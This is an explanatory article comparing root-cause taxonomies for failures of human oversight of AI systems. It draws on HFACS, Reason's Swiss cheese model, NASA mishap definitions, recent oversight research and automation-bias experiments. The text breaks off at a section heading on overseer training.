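# Root-cause taxonomies for failures of human oversight of AI

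## What human oversight of AI is and what counts as its failure

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when its operation or output creates a risk. The overseer is the person or team responsible for this work. A radiologist who checks a diagnostic tool's marks on a scan and a recruiter who reviews an automated ranking of applicants for unfairness are both overseers. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the Act obliges the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

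An oversight failure is an event in which oversight did not prevent or limit a harm that it existed to prevent, or made the harm worse. Afterwards, the organisation usually investigates the causes and sorts them under headings such as training, workload or technical faults. A fixed set of such headings is a root-cause taxonomy. Much of its vocabulary comes from medicine, aviation and spaceflight, where people were investigating accidents long before there were AI systems to oversee. The choice of heading affects what the organisation does next, such as running a training course or redesigning the system.

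### Monitoring, intervening and the three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" aimed at "sufficiently mitigating" the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. This working definition came out of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. Under it, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

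"Deliberate" means that somebody assigned the work. A nurse who happens to spot a wrong result was not the overseer, so if she had missed it, that would not have been an oversight failure. The definition includes "sufficiently" because some risk will always get through.

On this account, monitoring means detecting signals. The overseer looks for cues, such as an odd output, a low confidence score or a mismatch with an outside benchmark, and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. To intervene, the overseer may correct a single output, halt a process, flag a case, send the model back for retraining, or escalate the concern to someone with more authority or expertise.

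Gaube and colleagues divide this work into at least three layers, using the example of a tool that reads CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in the tool's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a system designer monitors many cases for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining because of patient reports. The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who notices that the tool keeps missing one kind of bleed can override it for each patient, but she can't retrain it, so she has to tell somebody who can. An investigation that looks only at the radiologist may therefore miss a failure in another layer.

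### A failure of the AI and a failure of oversight

The same framework separates the task layer, where the AI system does its job (often with a human user), from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. If the tool overlooks a bleed, the AI system has failed. If the radiologist then signs the report, oversight has failed too. Either failure can happen without the other. If she catches the miss, only the AI system has failed. If the tool is right and she wrongly overrules it, the harm comes entirely from the oversight. Gaube and colleagues cite several studies in which overseers introduced inaccuracies and biases of their own.

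The line is less clear in practice. Alerting software, dashboards and audit logs are part of oversight, so a warning that never appeared is an oversight failure even though a machine was at fault. The roles can also overlap in one person. When a radiologist uses an AI tool to reach a diagnosis and is also responsible for checking the tool, a single mistake counts as both a diagnostic error and an oversight failure. The investigator then has to ask whether she had the time and information to check the tool.

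"Failure" here describes an outcome and does not imply blame. Some errors leave no visible trace, and in some settings humans may be unable to oversee AI effectively. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### Where oversight can break down

Between the appearance of a problem and a successful intervention there are five points at which things can go wrong.

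| Point of failure | In the CT example |
|---|---|
| The problem was not visible | The radiologist's screen does not show the tool's confidence score |
| It was visible but the overseer did not notice | The score is there in small type, and she does not look at it |
| The overseer noticed but did not act | She sees a low score and takes it for excessive caution, or believes she may not overrule the tool |
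| The overseer acted too late or without effect | She corrects the report after the patient has gone home |
| The intervention did harm | She overrules a correct finding, and a bleed goes untreated |

The sequence roughly follows the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. Monitoring works only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer is capable of acting (which takes permission, skill and willingness) and the action is feasible in the time and at the cost the situation allows. The third row of the table combines two different problems. Misreading a warning requires a different remedy from reading it correctly but having no permission to act, and an incident report that records only "failed to act" does not distinguish the two.

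Finding the point of failure is also only the first step in finding the cause. If nobody noticed a visible error, the overseer may have been exhausted, the display may have made the error hard to spot, or there may have been no time to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Any grading error they missed would have counted as "not noticed", whatever the reason.

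### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a human overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if that person meets four conditions.

Understanding, which they call epistemic access, means knowing enough about the decision situation to do the job, even if that knowledge has gaps. It covers what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

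Power to intervene, or causal power, is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options," such as a stop button that doesn't work or the right to object in a workplace where nobody takes objections into account.

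Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can remove it. The job itself can also remove it. For example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles can be so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering.

The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and marks down applicants of colour may fully meet the other three conditions. In a milder case, an HR manager has to check an AI's shortlist for fairness and also invite only the strongest candidates, and these duties can conflict.

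Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because it works through the other conditions. A competent overseer is more likely to understand the situation and to use the available powers well. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as a strength, but it leaves an investigator to decide what would have counted as "sufficient" knowledge at the time.

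They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an overseer who lacked understanding, power or self-control was not morally responsible for averting the harm. Overseers themselves seem to partly share this view. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This shows how people perceive their own part, but does not settle whether they are right. An overseer who arrives drunk also lacks self-control, yet few people would excuse him. The obvious reply is that he was responsible for the earlier decision to drink, but then the inquiry has to include what happened before the failure.

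### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known account of why an inquiry should look for causes further back than the front line. He contrasted a person approach with a system approach. People who take the person approach attribute accidents to front-line workers' forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, and respond with discipline, retraining and more procedures. Those who take the system approach expect people to make errors and ask how and why the defences against those errors failed.

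Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

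The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an act or omission by someone directly involved, close in time to the harm, such as a radiologist approving the wrong report. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing, rules or management that existed before the event, perhaps for years. Reason traced latent conditions to the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, but noted that these decisions need not have been mistaken. A hospital that makes its alerts less sensitive to cut false alarms may have chosen sensibly and still left a hole. Latent conditions can provoke errors, as understaffing and time pressure do, or weaken a defence directly, as an alarm that nobody trusts does. In Reason's view, nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions. Investigators cannot easily foresee the exact form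 of the next active failure, but they can look for latent conditions before anything has happened.

Where an organisation relies on human oversight of an AI system, the overseer is one of the slices, but not an independent one. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for oneself, is especially likely when the machine works well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. A more reliable AI system can therefore open holes in the human slice behind it. Reason's model allows for this, since its holes move, but the image makes the slices look independent. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the more general point that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and, through it, the results, so an investigator who thinks in slices will look for holes.

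### Proximate cause, contributing factor and root cause

NASA (2017) gave stricter definitions in a directive on mishap investigations, which it has since revised. It defined a proximate cause as an event or condition that immediately preceded the undesired outcome and directly produced it, and without which the outcome would not have occurred. A contributing factor may have helped to produce the outcome, but removing it alone would not have prevented it. A root cause is an earlier organisational factor that started the chain of events and whose removal would have prevented the outcome. A mishap typically has several root causes.

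Suppose a patient with a bleed goes home. The proximate cause is that the radiologist approved a report listing the scan as clear. An earlier cause is that the screen did not show the tool's low confidence score, and a still earlier one is that the hospital bought the tool without asking any radiologist to try it. The purchase is a root cause in NASA's sense. The late hour may have been a contributing factor.

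NASA's analysts had to continue until they found organisational factors or ran out of data. Under that rule and definition, a careless individual can never be a root cause. NASA had earlier defined the term less consistently. Its *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) criticised the agency's procedures and courses for using several definitions, and noted that people interpreted the term in many different ways. A looser usage suits oversight better because it leaves open where the fault lies. In this usage, a contributing factor is any condition that made the failure more likely or more harmful, and a root cause is a contributing factor at which investigators stop because they expect correcting it to prevent a recurrence.

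An analysis has to stop somewhere, because every cause has causes of its own. The hospital skipped the trial because its budget was tight, and the budget was tight because of a decision higher up. Rasmussen observed in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. The tool's vendor might stop at the radiologist and say the radiologist should have looked harder. The radiologist might stop at the screen, and a regulator might stop at the hospital's decision to buy the tool. All three can have the facts right, but they differ in what they want to know and what they can change.

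Stopping an investigation too early can allow a failure to recur. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights before the troubled crewed mission. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that the earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. A later independent investigation went much further back and identified three root causes, the first being that NASA had managed Boeing at too great a distance and so lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence.

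In *The Field Guide*, Dekker (2017) goes further than Rasmussen and denies that root or primary causes exist. This is hard to dispute if a root cause is something investigators discover at the bottom of the causal chain. But an organisation still has to decide where to intervene, and "root cause" can name that decision, provided nobody mistakes it for a discovery.

### The six categories

Published schemes divide causes in different ways. For the failure of human oversight, six headings cover most of the ground:

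- Personnel: the overseer lacked the ability, fitness, attention or intentions that the role needed, for reasons other than missing instruction.
- Training: the overseer had not learned, or had not practised, what the role required.
- Workload: the number, pace or monotony of cases left too little time or attention for each.
- Procedural: the rule for what to check, when to act or whom to tell was missing, wrong or unworkable.
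- Technical: the tools of oversight (logs, alerts, displays, stop controls) failed, or did not show or do what the overseer needed.
- Authority: the overseer had no power to intervene, did not know of it, or could not use it in practice.

These headings do not match the four conditions one for one. Sterz and colleagues note that training could in principle improve all four, and that time pressure can damage understanding and, in extreme cases, the power to intervene. The headings also overlap. The bored overseer of the vehicle fleet lost attention because the work was monotonous, so the failure could be classed under personnel or workload. The choice depends on whether the investigator stops at the lapse in attention or goes on to ask what caused it.

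## The category schemes in use and how they line up

Whether a bored overseer is classified as a personnel case or a workload case affects the remedy. In April 2025, two men got firearms past an AI-powered security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The scanner had flagged both of them for a second check, but nobody used a metal-detecting wand on them. The first explanation to circulate was "human error". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer two more specific possibilities. The guards may have been tired, since a match crowd arrives all at once, or they may have lost trust in a scanner that mostly raised false alarms. More guards or shorter shifts would address tiredness, but restoring trust would require fewer false alarms. "Human error" covers both causes, so it doesn't help the stadium choose a remedy.

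### What a taxonomy has to do

A taxonomy of causes should have a place for every case, separate cases that differ, and lead to a remedy. These goals conflict. Having very few categories gives every case a place but groups unlike cases together, while having a hundred lets the analyst be precise but often requires choosing between similar ones. Adding an "other" category also gives every case a place, but it doesn't help the analyst identify what to fix.

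How much the categories can acceptably overlap depends on how they are used. An investigator trying to prevent one failure from recurring loses little if a cause fits two categories, as long as they consider both. Overlap is a bigger problem for an organisation that counts causes across hundreds of incidents, because its totals will partly reflect arbitrary choices between categories.

Two relevant standards have been in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the draft stage in November 2025, gives organisations of all types guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. The third part of *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards bodies CEN/CENELEC, sets out terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or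 into service. Neither public summary mentions a way to classify oversight failures, and no other body seems to have issued an agreed scheme. The six labels, from personnel to authority, are therefore a working convention, and an organisation could use a different number.

### HFACS and its four levels

The best-developed scheme for human failures, usually known as HFACS, comes from military aviation. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) described it in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They started from the common estimate that human error contributes to 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and wrote that stopping there is like telling patients they are "sick". They admired Reason's Swiss cheese model but complained that it never specified what the holes were. To find out, they analyzed more than 300 naval aviation accidents, and later refined the scheme with data from the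 US Army, the Air Force and civil aviation bodies.

It has four levels, which an investigator works through backwards from the accident:

- Unsafe acts are what the crew did or failed to do.
- Preconditions are the circumstances that affected the crew, such as fatigue or poor communication.
- Unsafe supervision covers decisions by those directly in charge. One example is sending two inexperienced pilots up together at night into bad weather.
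- Organisational influences lie further back, as when budget cuts reduce training and flying hours.

In its widely used form, HFACS divides these levels into 19 categories.

Shappell and Wiegmann split unsafe acts into errors and violations. A skill-based error is a slip in something the person does almost without thinking. Their classic example is a crew so absorbed by a burned-out warning light that nobody notices the aircraft descending into the ground. In a decision error, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong. A perceptual error is a wrong response to a misleading impression, such as a visual illusion at night. The illusion itself does not count as the error. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks the rules. Violations may be routine, meaning habitual and often tolerated by those in authority, or exceptional.

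Most of this carries over to the oversight of AI. Suppose a radiologist approves an AI tool's report without opening the scan. If she forgot, that is a skill-based error. If she judged that the tool could be trusted with this kind of scan, it is a decision error. If a rule requires her to open every scan and the whole department ignores that rule, it is a routine violation, and disciplining only her would leave the habit in place.

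### How an analyst gets from a fact to a code

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) is a much more detailed version of the scheme, dividing the four levels into about a hundred codes. In the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, the safety organisations of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Air Force agreed to use this version for all their mishaps.

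Investigators first reconstruct the events and ask what allowed each abnormal one to occur. Next, they work out how the causes relate, for instance whether a staffing decision led directly to the error or only created the conditions for it. They choose codes only after these two steps, and then write a statement tying each code to the evidence. If a statement is hard to write, the code probably does not apply, or the investigators need to go back to the evidence. Choosing codes this late makes it harder to start from a favourite code and look for facts to fit it.

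A made-up case shows how the third step works. At four in the morning, a radiologist approves a report that lists a scan as clear. The AI tool missed a bleed, but the screen shows its low confidence score in small type. This is her eightieth scan of the night, because the hospital cut the shift from two radiologists to one.

The analyst begins with the act and asks whether the overseer knowingly broke a rule. If she had, the analyst would have to pick exactly one of three codes, for a workaround, a widespread habit or plain indiscipline. She meant to check the score but missed it, so this was an error. Checking the score is a routine task, so the miss was a performance error, and the closest code is a breakdown in visual scan or instrument cross-check.

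The next level, preconditions, includes "inattention", for a person who did not stay alert, and "task saturation", for a person who had more information than they could process in the time available. Eighty scans for one radiologist suggest task saturation. The small type falls under a separate code for problems with instruments and warning systems. The supervisory level includes a code for failing to provide enough staff. Once the analyst has blamed the display, the rules also require a search for organisational causes behind it. In this case, the hospital had bought poorly designed equipment.

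Coding one missed number this way gives five codes on four levels. With the six labels, the same findings would get only two, workload and technical. Two labels are easier to read and count, but they don't show who could have done something about each problem.

The codes come with rules for borderline cases, which do much to keep the categories distinct. The U.S. Department of Defense does not count it as a fault of a training programme if the programme was adequate but the person did not absorb it, or forgot it under stress. Nor does it count failure to follow a written procedure as a fault of the procedure if the procedure was available, correct and simple. Anyone who uses the six labels will need similar rules, because investigators are likely to disagree about cases such as "she was trained but forgot" and "the rule was there but nobody used it".

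Some of the rules are open to question because they treat similar habits differently. When a person has learned to ignore an alarm because it is usually false, the rules assign a code for the warning system, which counts as an equipment fault. But relying on an automated system because it is usually right may be coded as inattention, a condition of the person, since the definition of inattention lists over-reliance on automation as a possible cause. Both habits are responses to the machine's record. The Department reduces the problem by advising that inattention should rarely be the only code, but the default is still awkward for AI oversight, where over-reliance is one of the main worries.

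The Department also states that every unsafe act will have at least one "individual precondition". Taken literally, this leaves no way to record that an alert and competent person did what anyone would have done when looking at the same screen. The closest code is change blindness, which the Department lists as a condition of the individual even though it calls it "a universal limitation of human attention".

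The advice to consider which codes best support the corrective actions needed helps with a single case, but it also means that a tally of codes partly measures what investigators thought they could fix.

Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, reviewed 15 years of work with the scheme in aviation, rail, shipping and road traffic. They found it useful for tracing causes back from the front line, but noted that the same factor can fit on several levels, which may make coding less consistent. They also found that HFACS covers dependence on automation and misplaced trust in automation poorly, so an organisation that borrows it for AI oversight would have to add detail on both.

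### An industrial ancestor

Industry also uses labels such as "training deficiency". In 1992 the US Department of Energy issued guidance on root cause analysis for incidents at its facilities, with seven headings: equipment or material problem, procedure problem, personnel error, design problem, training deficiency, management problem and external phenomenon. Each heading branched into narrower codes. An analyst who chose training deficiency would then pick a code such as no training or too little practice.

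The headings were based on the idea that any task needs equipment, procedures and people. How good the equipment is depends on its design, and how well people perform depends on their training. Somebody has to manage all of this, and any remaining causes are external.

Four of the six labels have obvious forerunners in this list, but workload and authority do not. An analyst would probably have had to put those two under management problems, where they are easy to lose among everything else managers do. Similarly, the Naval Safety Command lists codes for unit workload, insufficient unit staffing and intimidation by a superior's rank among the additions in version 8.0 of the military scheme, after the services had used the previous version for over a decade. The scheme already covered parts of these ideas elsewhere, but the additions made it easier to record them as failures of supervision.

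### Schemes made for AI

Chiodo and colleagues propose five categories for the failure of arrangements with a "human in the loop", and order them from the purely digital to the social:

1. Failure of the machine components, such as biased or unexpected outputs.
2. Failure of the process and workflow, such as too little time to react or too little power for the human.
3. Failure at the human–machine interface, such as incomprehensible outputs or insufficient training.
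4. Failure of the human component, such as fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage.
5. Exogenous circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or expectations.

The categories grew out of ethics consultations. Between 2020 and 2022, one of the researchers advised more than 25 startups in an accelerator programme for AI companies and held in-depth workshops with three other firms. The founders and engineers understood well how their technology might fail, but their understanding of how people and technology might fail together was much less consistent. Several times the researcher heard some version of "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology". The four categories other than the machine are an attempt to divide up the failures that this view groups together as human error. The group then compared its list with the research literature and found many of the same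 failures, categorised differently. The group describes its choice of five categories as pragmatic.

This is a reasonable way to find out which distinctions developers miss. It provides weaker evidence of how oversight fails than the 300 accidents behind HFACS, because the startups were mostly discussing what could go wrong and the researchers don't count how often each theme came up. Some of the examples have little to do with oversight, such as whether to use separate encryption keys for different clients. The scheme is best read as a checklist. Chiodo and colleagues say the items under each heading are not exhaustive, and nearly all the headings end with some kind of "other".

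They apply the categories to the 2019 Notre-Dame fire. The detection system was too simple to be called AI, but it depended on people to check its warnings. It sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location, which they class as an incomplete output. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone (insufficient training, unrealistic expectations). He had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check (insufficient reaction time), and the guard went into the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, but could not reach him. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

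The labels fit, but some can be applied without establishing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues classify the call to the manager as "lacking courage", a failure of the human component, and add insufficient support and insufficient power. But a new employee who calls his manager may also be doing what he believes the rules require. In that case the cause is procedural, and more courage would not have helped. Identifying the cause would require both the written instructions and an interview.

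Gaube and colleagues use a coarser division into three groups. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. Technical factors include the model's reliability, the detection of failures and the overseer's display. Organisational factors include time, resources and clear responsibilities. Sterz and colleagues have nearly the same three groups, which they call technical design, individual factors and environment. Both teams meant these as things to get right when setting up oversight. The groups can also be used to classify what went wrong, but they are broad, since "organisational" would cover both a missing rule and an absent colleague.

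*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a third scheme, which classifies the failures of AI agents themselves. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as browsers. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for instance its training data. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper cites HFACS as a model, and the two vocabularies are similar enough to cause confusion, since "cognitive error" here means an error by the software.

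In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent should look up a buyer's order history, but a limit on requests sometimes prevents this and it gives generic advice instead. Their scheme classes the limit as a contextual factor. If a supervisor reviewed the conversations and noticed nothing, the scheme would explain the agent's error but not why she missed it. An investigation needs to explain both and keep the explanations separate, or a finding about the agent's "understanding" may be attributed to the supervisor.

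Ezell and colleagues also advise putting a factor that fits two headings under whichever one best helps to identify a remedy. For example, an agent's reward function (the score that developers train it to maximise) could go under either system or task, because it is part of the system but also expresses the task. This rule works for a single investigation, but it has the same drawback as the similar military advice when someone counts factors across investigations.

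### How the schemes line up

The table shows approximately where each of the six labels would go in the other schemes. Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no column because all three of its factors concern the agent and would belong in the last row.

| Label | U.S. Department of Defense (HFACS 8.0) | Chiodo and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Condition of Sterz and colleagues at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
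| Personnel | Mental and physical conditions, state of mind, indiscipline | Human component | Human | Self-control, fitting intentions |
| Training | Training conditions, ineffective training programmes | Human–machine interface | Human | Any of the four |
| Workload | Task saturation, pace of operations, too few staff | Process and workflow, human component, exogenous circumstances | Organisational | Understanding, self-control, sometimes power to intervene |
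| Procedural | Unclear, impractical or missing written guidance | Process and workflow, interface | Organisational | Understanding |
| Technical | Instruments and warnings, controls, communication equipment | Interface, process and workflow | Technical | Understanding, power to intervene |
| Authority | Intimidation by rank, unclear chain of command | Process and workflow, human component | Organisational | Power to intervene |
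| None of the six | Organisational culture, funding, flawed doctrine | Machine components, exogenous circumstances | Technical (reliability of the model) | None directly |

The schemes differ most on where to put training. Chiodo and colleagues class it as an interface problem, along with poor documentation and confusing displays, because in all these cases the human does not understand the machine. This grouping is partly reasonable, since a clearer display can make a training course unnecessary. But a manager who reads "interface failure" will probably call the software supplier instead of the training department.

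None of the schemes has a separate category for authority. This makes sense in HFACS because pilots have controls and are clearly allowed to use them, so the relevant codes mainly cover junior officers who are afraid to speak up. An AI overseer may have no controls, or may need a manager's permission to use them. This is the best argument for keeping authority as a separate label.

The last column shows why the four conditions cannot replace the labels. According to Sterz and colleagues, exhaustion can undermine an overseer's understanding, self-control and intentions at once. The conditions describe what the overseer lacked at the moment of failure, but an investigator still needs the labels to record why.

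### What the six labels leave out

HFACS codes also record the level at which something went wrong, which the six labels do not. Inadequate training can be coded as an untrained worker, a supervisor who failed to train the worker, or a school with a poor course. If investigators choose the code for the untrained worker, the U.S. Department of Defense requires them to examine the other two levels as well. Under the six labels, all three are "training". Investigators could easily fix this by recording the level next to the label, such as overseer, supervisor, organisation or outside body.

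This covers much of what would otherwise be missing. Senior managers, for example, have no label, but when they cut a budget, the effect on oversight counts as a workload cause at the level of the organisation. Chiodo and colleagues handle this less well because they list insufficient resources and poor safety culture under exogenous circumstances, together with political pressure and unexpected shocks, although a company's management usually controls its resources and shapes its culture. The military scheme has codes for both within the organisation, where somebody can be asked to change them.

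Causes that involve suppliers are harder to classify. If a hospital cannot enlarge the confidence score because the vendor controls the display, the cause is technical, but only the vendor can fix it. HFACS has a code for buying unsuitable equipment, but it mainly covers the buyer's part. The startups that Chiodo and colleagues advised tended to see users' mistakes as someone else's responsibility, and a hospital could say the same about the vendor's display, so what counts as "outside" depends on who is investigating.

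Laws and public expectations can also be causes. French fire alarms do not notify the fire brigade automatically, a rule meant to prevent false callouts. At Notre-Dame, this made the whole response depend on a few people. Lv and colleagues report that HFACS studies have often paid little attention to causes outside the organisation, and that some researchers have added a level for regulation or the wider environment. Few organisations can act on findings about such causes on their own, but a regulator that reads many reports could.

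The decision to rely on human oversight in the first place fits these schemes less neatly. Chiodo and colleagues describe it using the theory of computation, treating the machine as an algorithm that sometimes asks a human a question. They call a question "real" if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Trivial monitoring has no real questions, and the human can only let the machine continue or stop it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to take or leave. An endpoint action has exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer becomes the output, as when the planner offers several routes to choose from. An involved interaction has several, perhaps with no fixed limit, as when the planner keeps asking about the journey and adjusts its plan to the answers. Mathematically, the three correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.

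Chiodo and colleagues expect each oversight arrangement to fail in its own way. Where the human can only stop the machine, the likely problems are fatigue, automation bias and reluctance to intervene. Where everything depends on one final decision, a poor display or late notice does more damage. Long exchanges between human and machine can wear people down and blur who is responsible for what. They argue this from the structure of the arrangements and a few cases, without counting failures, so it is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. It is a reason for caution when a series of failures is attributed to "personnel" and the people involved could only press stop.

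In some arrangements no overseer could have succeeded. Chiodo and colleagues cite research on a hiring algorithm whose systematic bias many people may have been unable to detect. An investigator might record a recruiter who repeatedly approves biased rankings as inattentive, untrained or overworked, and the company might respond with a course or a second recruiter. Neither would help if the bias shows up only in statistics over thousands of applicants. HFACS has a code for "flawed doctrine", meaning a concept of operations that is unsound or accepts unnecessary risk. The six labels have nothing similar, so an investigator who uses them should first ask whether a rested, well-trained person with the same screen and the same powers could have caught the error. If not, the company needs a statistical test of the algorithm, or a different algorithm, more than it needs a better overseer.

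## Causes that concern the overseer: personnel, training and workload

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends granting or refusing each application, and a human reviewer confirms or overturns the recommendation. A reviewer confirms a refusal even though a payslip in the file shows that the applicant qualifies. If she was tired after a night with a sick child, the cause is personnel. If nobody had taught her that the system often misreads payslips, the cause is training. If she had two minutes for a check that takes four, the cause is workload. All three causes leave the same record of her confirming the refusal without opening the payslip.

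Investigators therefore have to make comparisons that go beyond the file. If the reviewer misses more payslip errors than colleagues who took the same course and have the same queue, the cause probably lies with her. If reviewers who were taught about the payslip problem catch these errors and the others don't, the cause is more likely training. If everyone misses more when the queue is long, the cause is workload. Real offices rarely allow such clean comparisons, but experiments do, and several recent ones are relevant to these three categories.

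### Competence, fatigue and conflicting motives

An overseer who can't do a task well will struggle to judge an AI system's attempt at it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers from the platform Prolific on tutoring decisions. In most versions of the display, the crowd workers followed wrong AI suggestions more often than the tutors did. But expertise gave only partial protection. Participants who saw wrong suggestions made more wrong decisions than those who saw none, and when the AI gave only its written reasoning, the tutors did not do significantly better than the crowd workers.

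To test for a competence gap, investigators can give the reviewer similar files with plenty of time and no recommendation attached. If she still overlooks payslips, she lacks the ability, and they should find out whether anyone tried to teach her. If she catches them, her original mistake had another cause.

Fatigue belongs under personnel when it comes from outside the job and under workload when the shift caused it. The roster and the time of the error help separate the two. A payslip reviewer who makes mistakes from the start of a shift at nine in the morning probably arrived tired, while a whole team that gets worse after the fifth hour has a problem with its shifts.

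A reviewer with a conflict of interest should mostly miss the errors that benefit them. Suppose the office pays reviewers a bonus for keeping spending low. A reviewer who wants the bonus would let wrong refusals through and catch wrong grants, whereas a tired reviewer would miss both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends role separation, so that nobody who oversees an output also benefits from its approval. Because the office pays the bonus, a new reviewer would have the same motive, so investigators should also record an organisational cause.

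### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that people make when they accept a system's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, they follow incorrect advice. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The reviewer who confirmed the wrong refusal made an error of commission. If the system were supposed to flag forged documents, a reviewer who let one pass because the system had not flagged it would have made an error of omission.

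The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
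|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how often radiologists are misled at work, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a tool that erred this often would probably not stay in use. But they make it hard to attribute automation bias to a few careless people, as a personnel finding tends to do.

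The bias also varies with the conditions of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude towards AI, or if correcting it took extra effort, which depends on the design of the task rather than on the person.

If a persuasive AI explanation misled the overseer and a plainer screen would not have, the cause of the error is at least partly technical. In the experiments behind *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged material with different kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence and reasoning along with its judgment had less than half the odds of answering correctly that unassisted raters had. Those who saw only its judgment did slightly worse than unassisted raters,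 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some people also check less on purpose. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the available time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One user checked the system's work closely at first, then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A person who stops checking for this reason will not notice if the system later gets worse.

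To establish automation bias, investigators ideally need to know what the overseer thought before seeing the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a measure that counts the cases in which people abandon a correct initial judgment for an incorrect AI output. Most workplaces record only the final decision, so investigators can instead give the same file, without the recommendation, to several comparable reviewers. If most of them notice what the original reviewer missed, the recommendation probably led that reviewer to miss it. If they miss it too, the case was difficult or nobody had taught them what to look for.

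*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made a similar comparison for court reviews, counting the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted ones got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost by following the rest. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable. An investigator should record it as a personnel cause only if the reviewer relied on the system more than colleagues did in the same conditions. Otherwise, "automation bias" describes the error without explaining it, and the investigator still has to find out what made checking so difficult or unrewarding.

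### What the overseer never learned, or has forgotten

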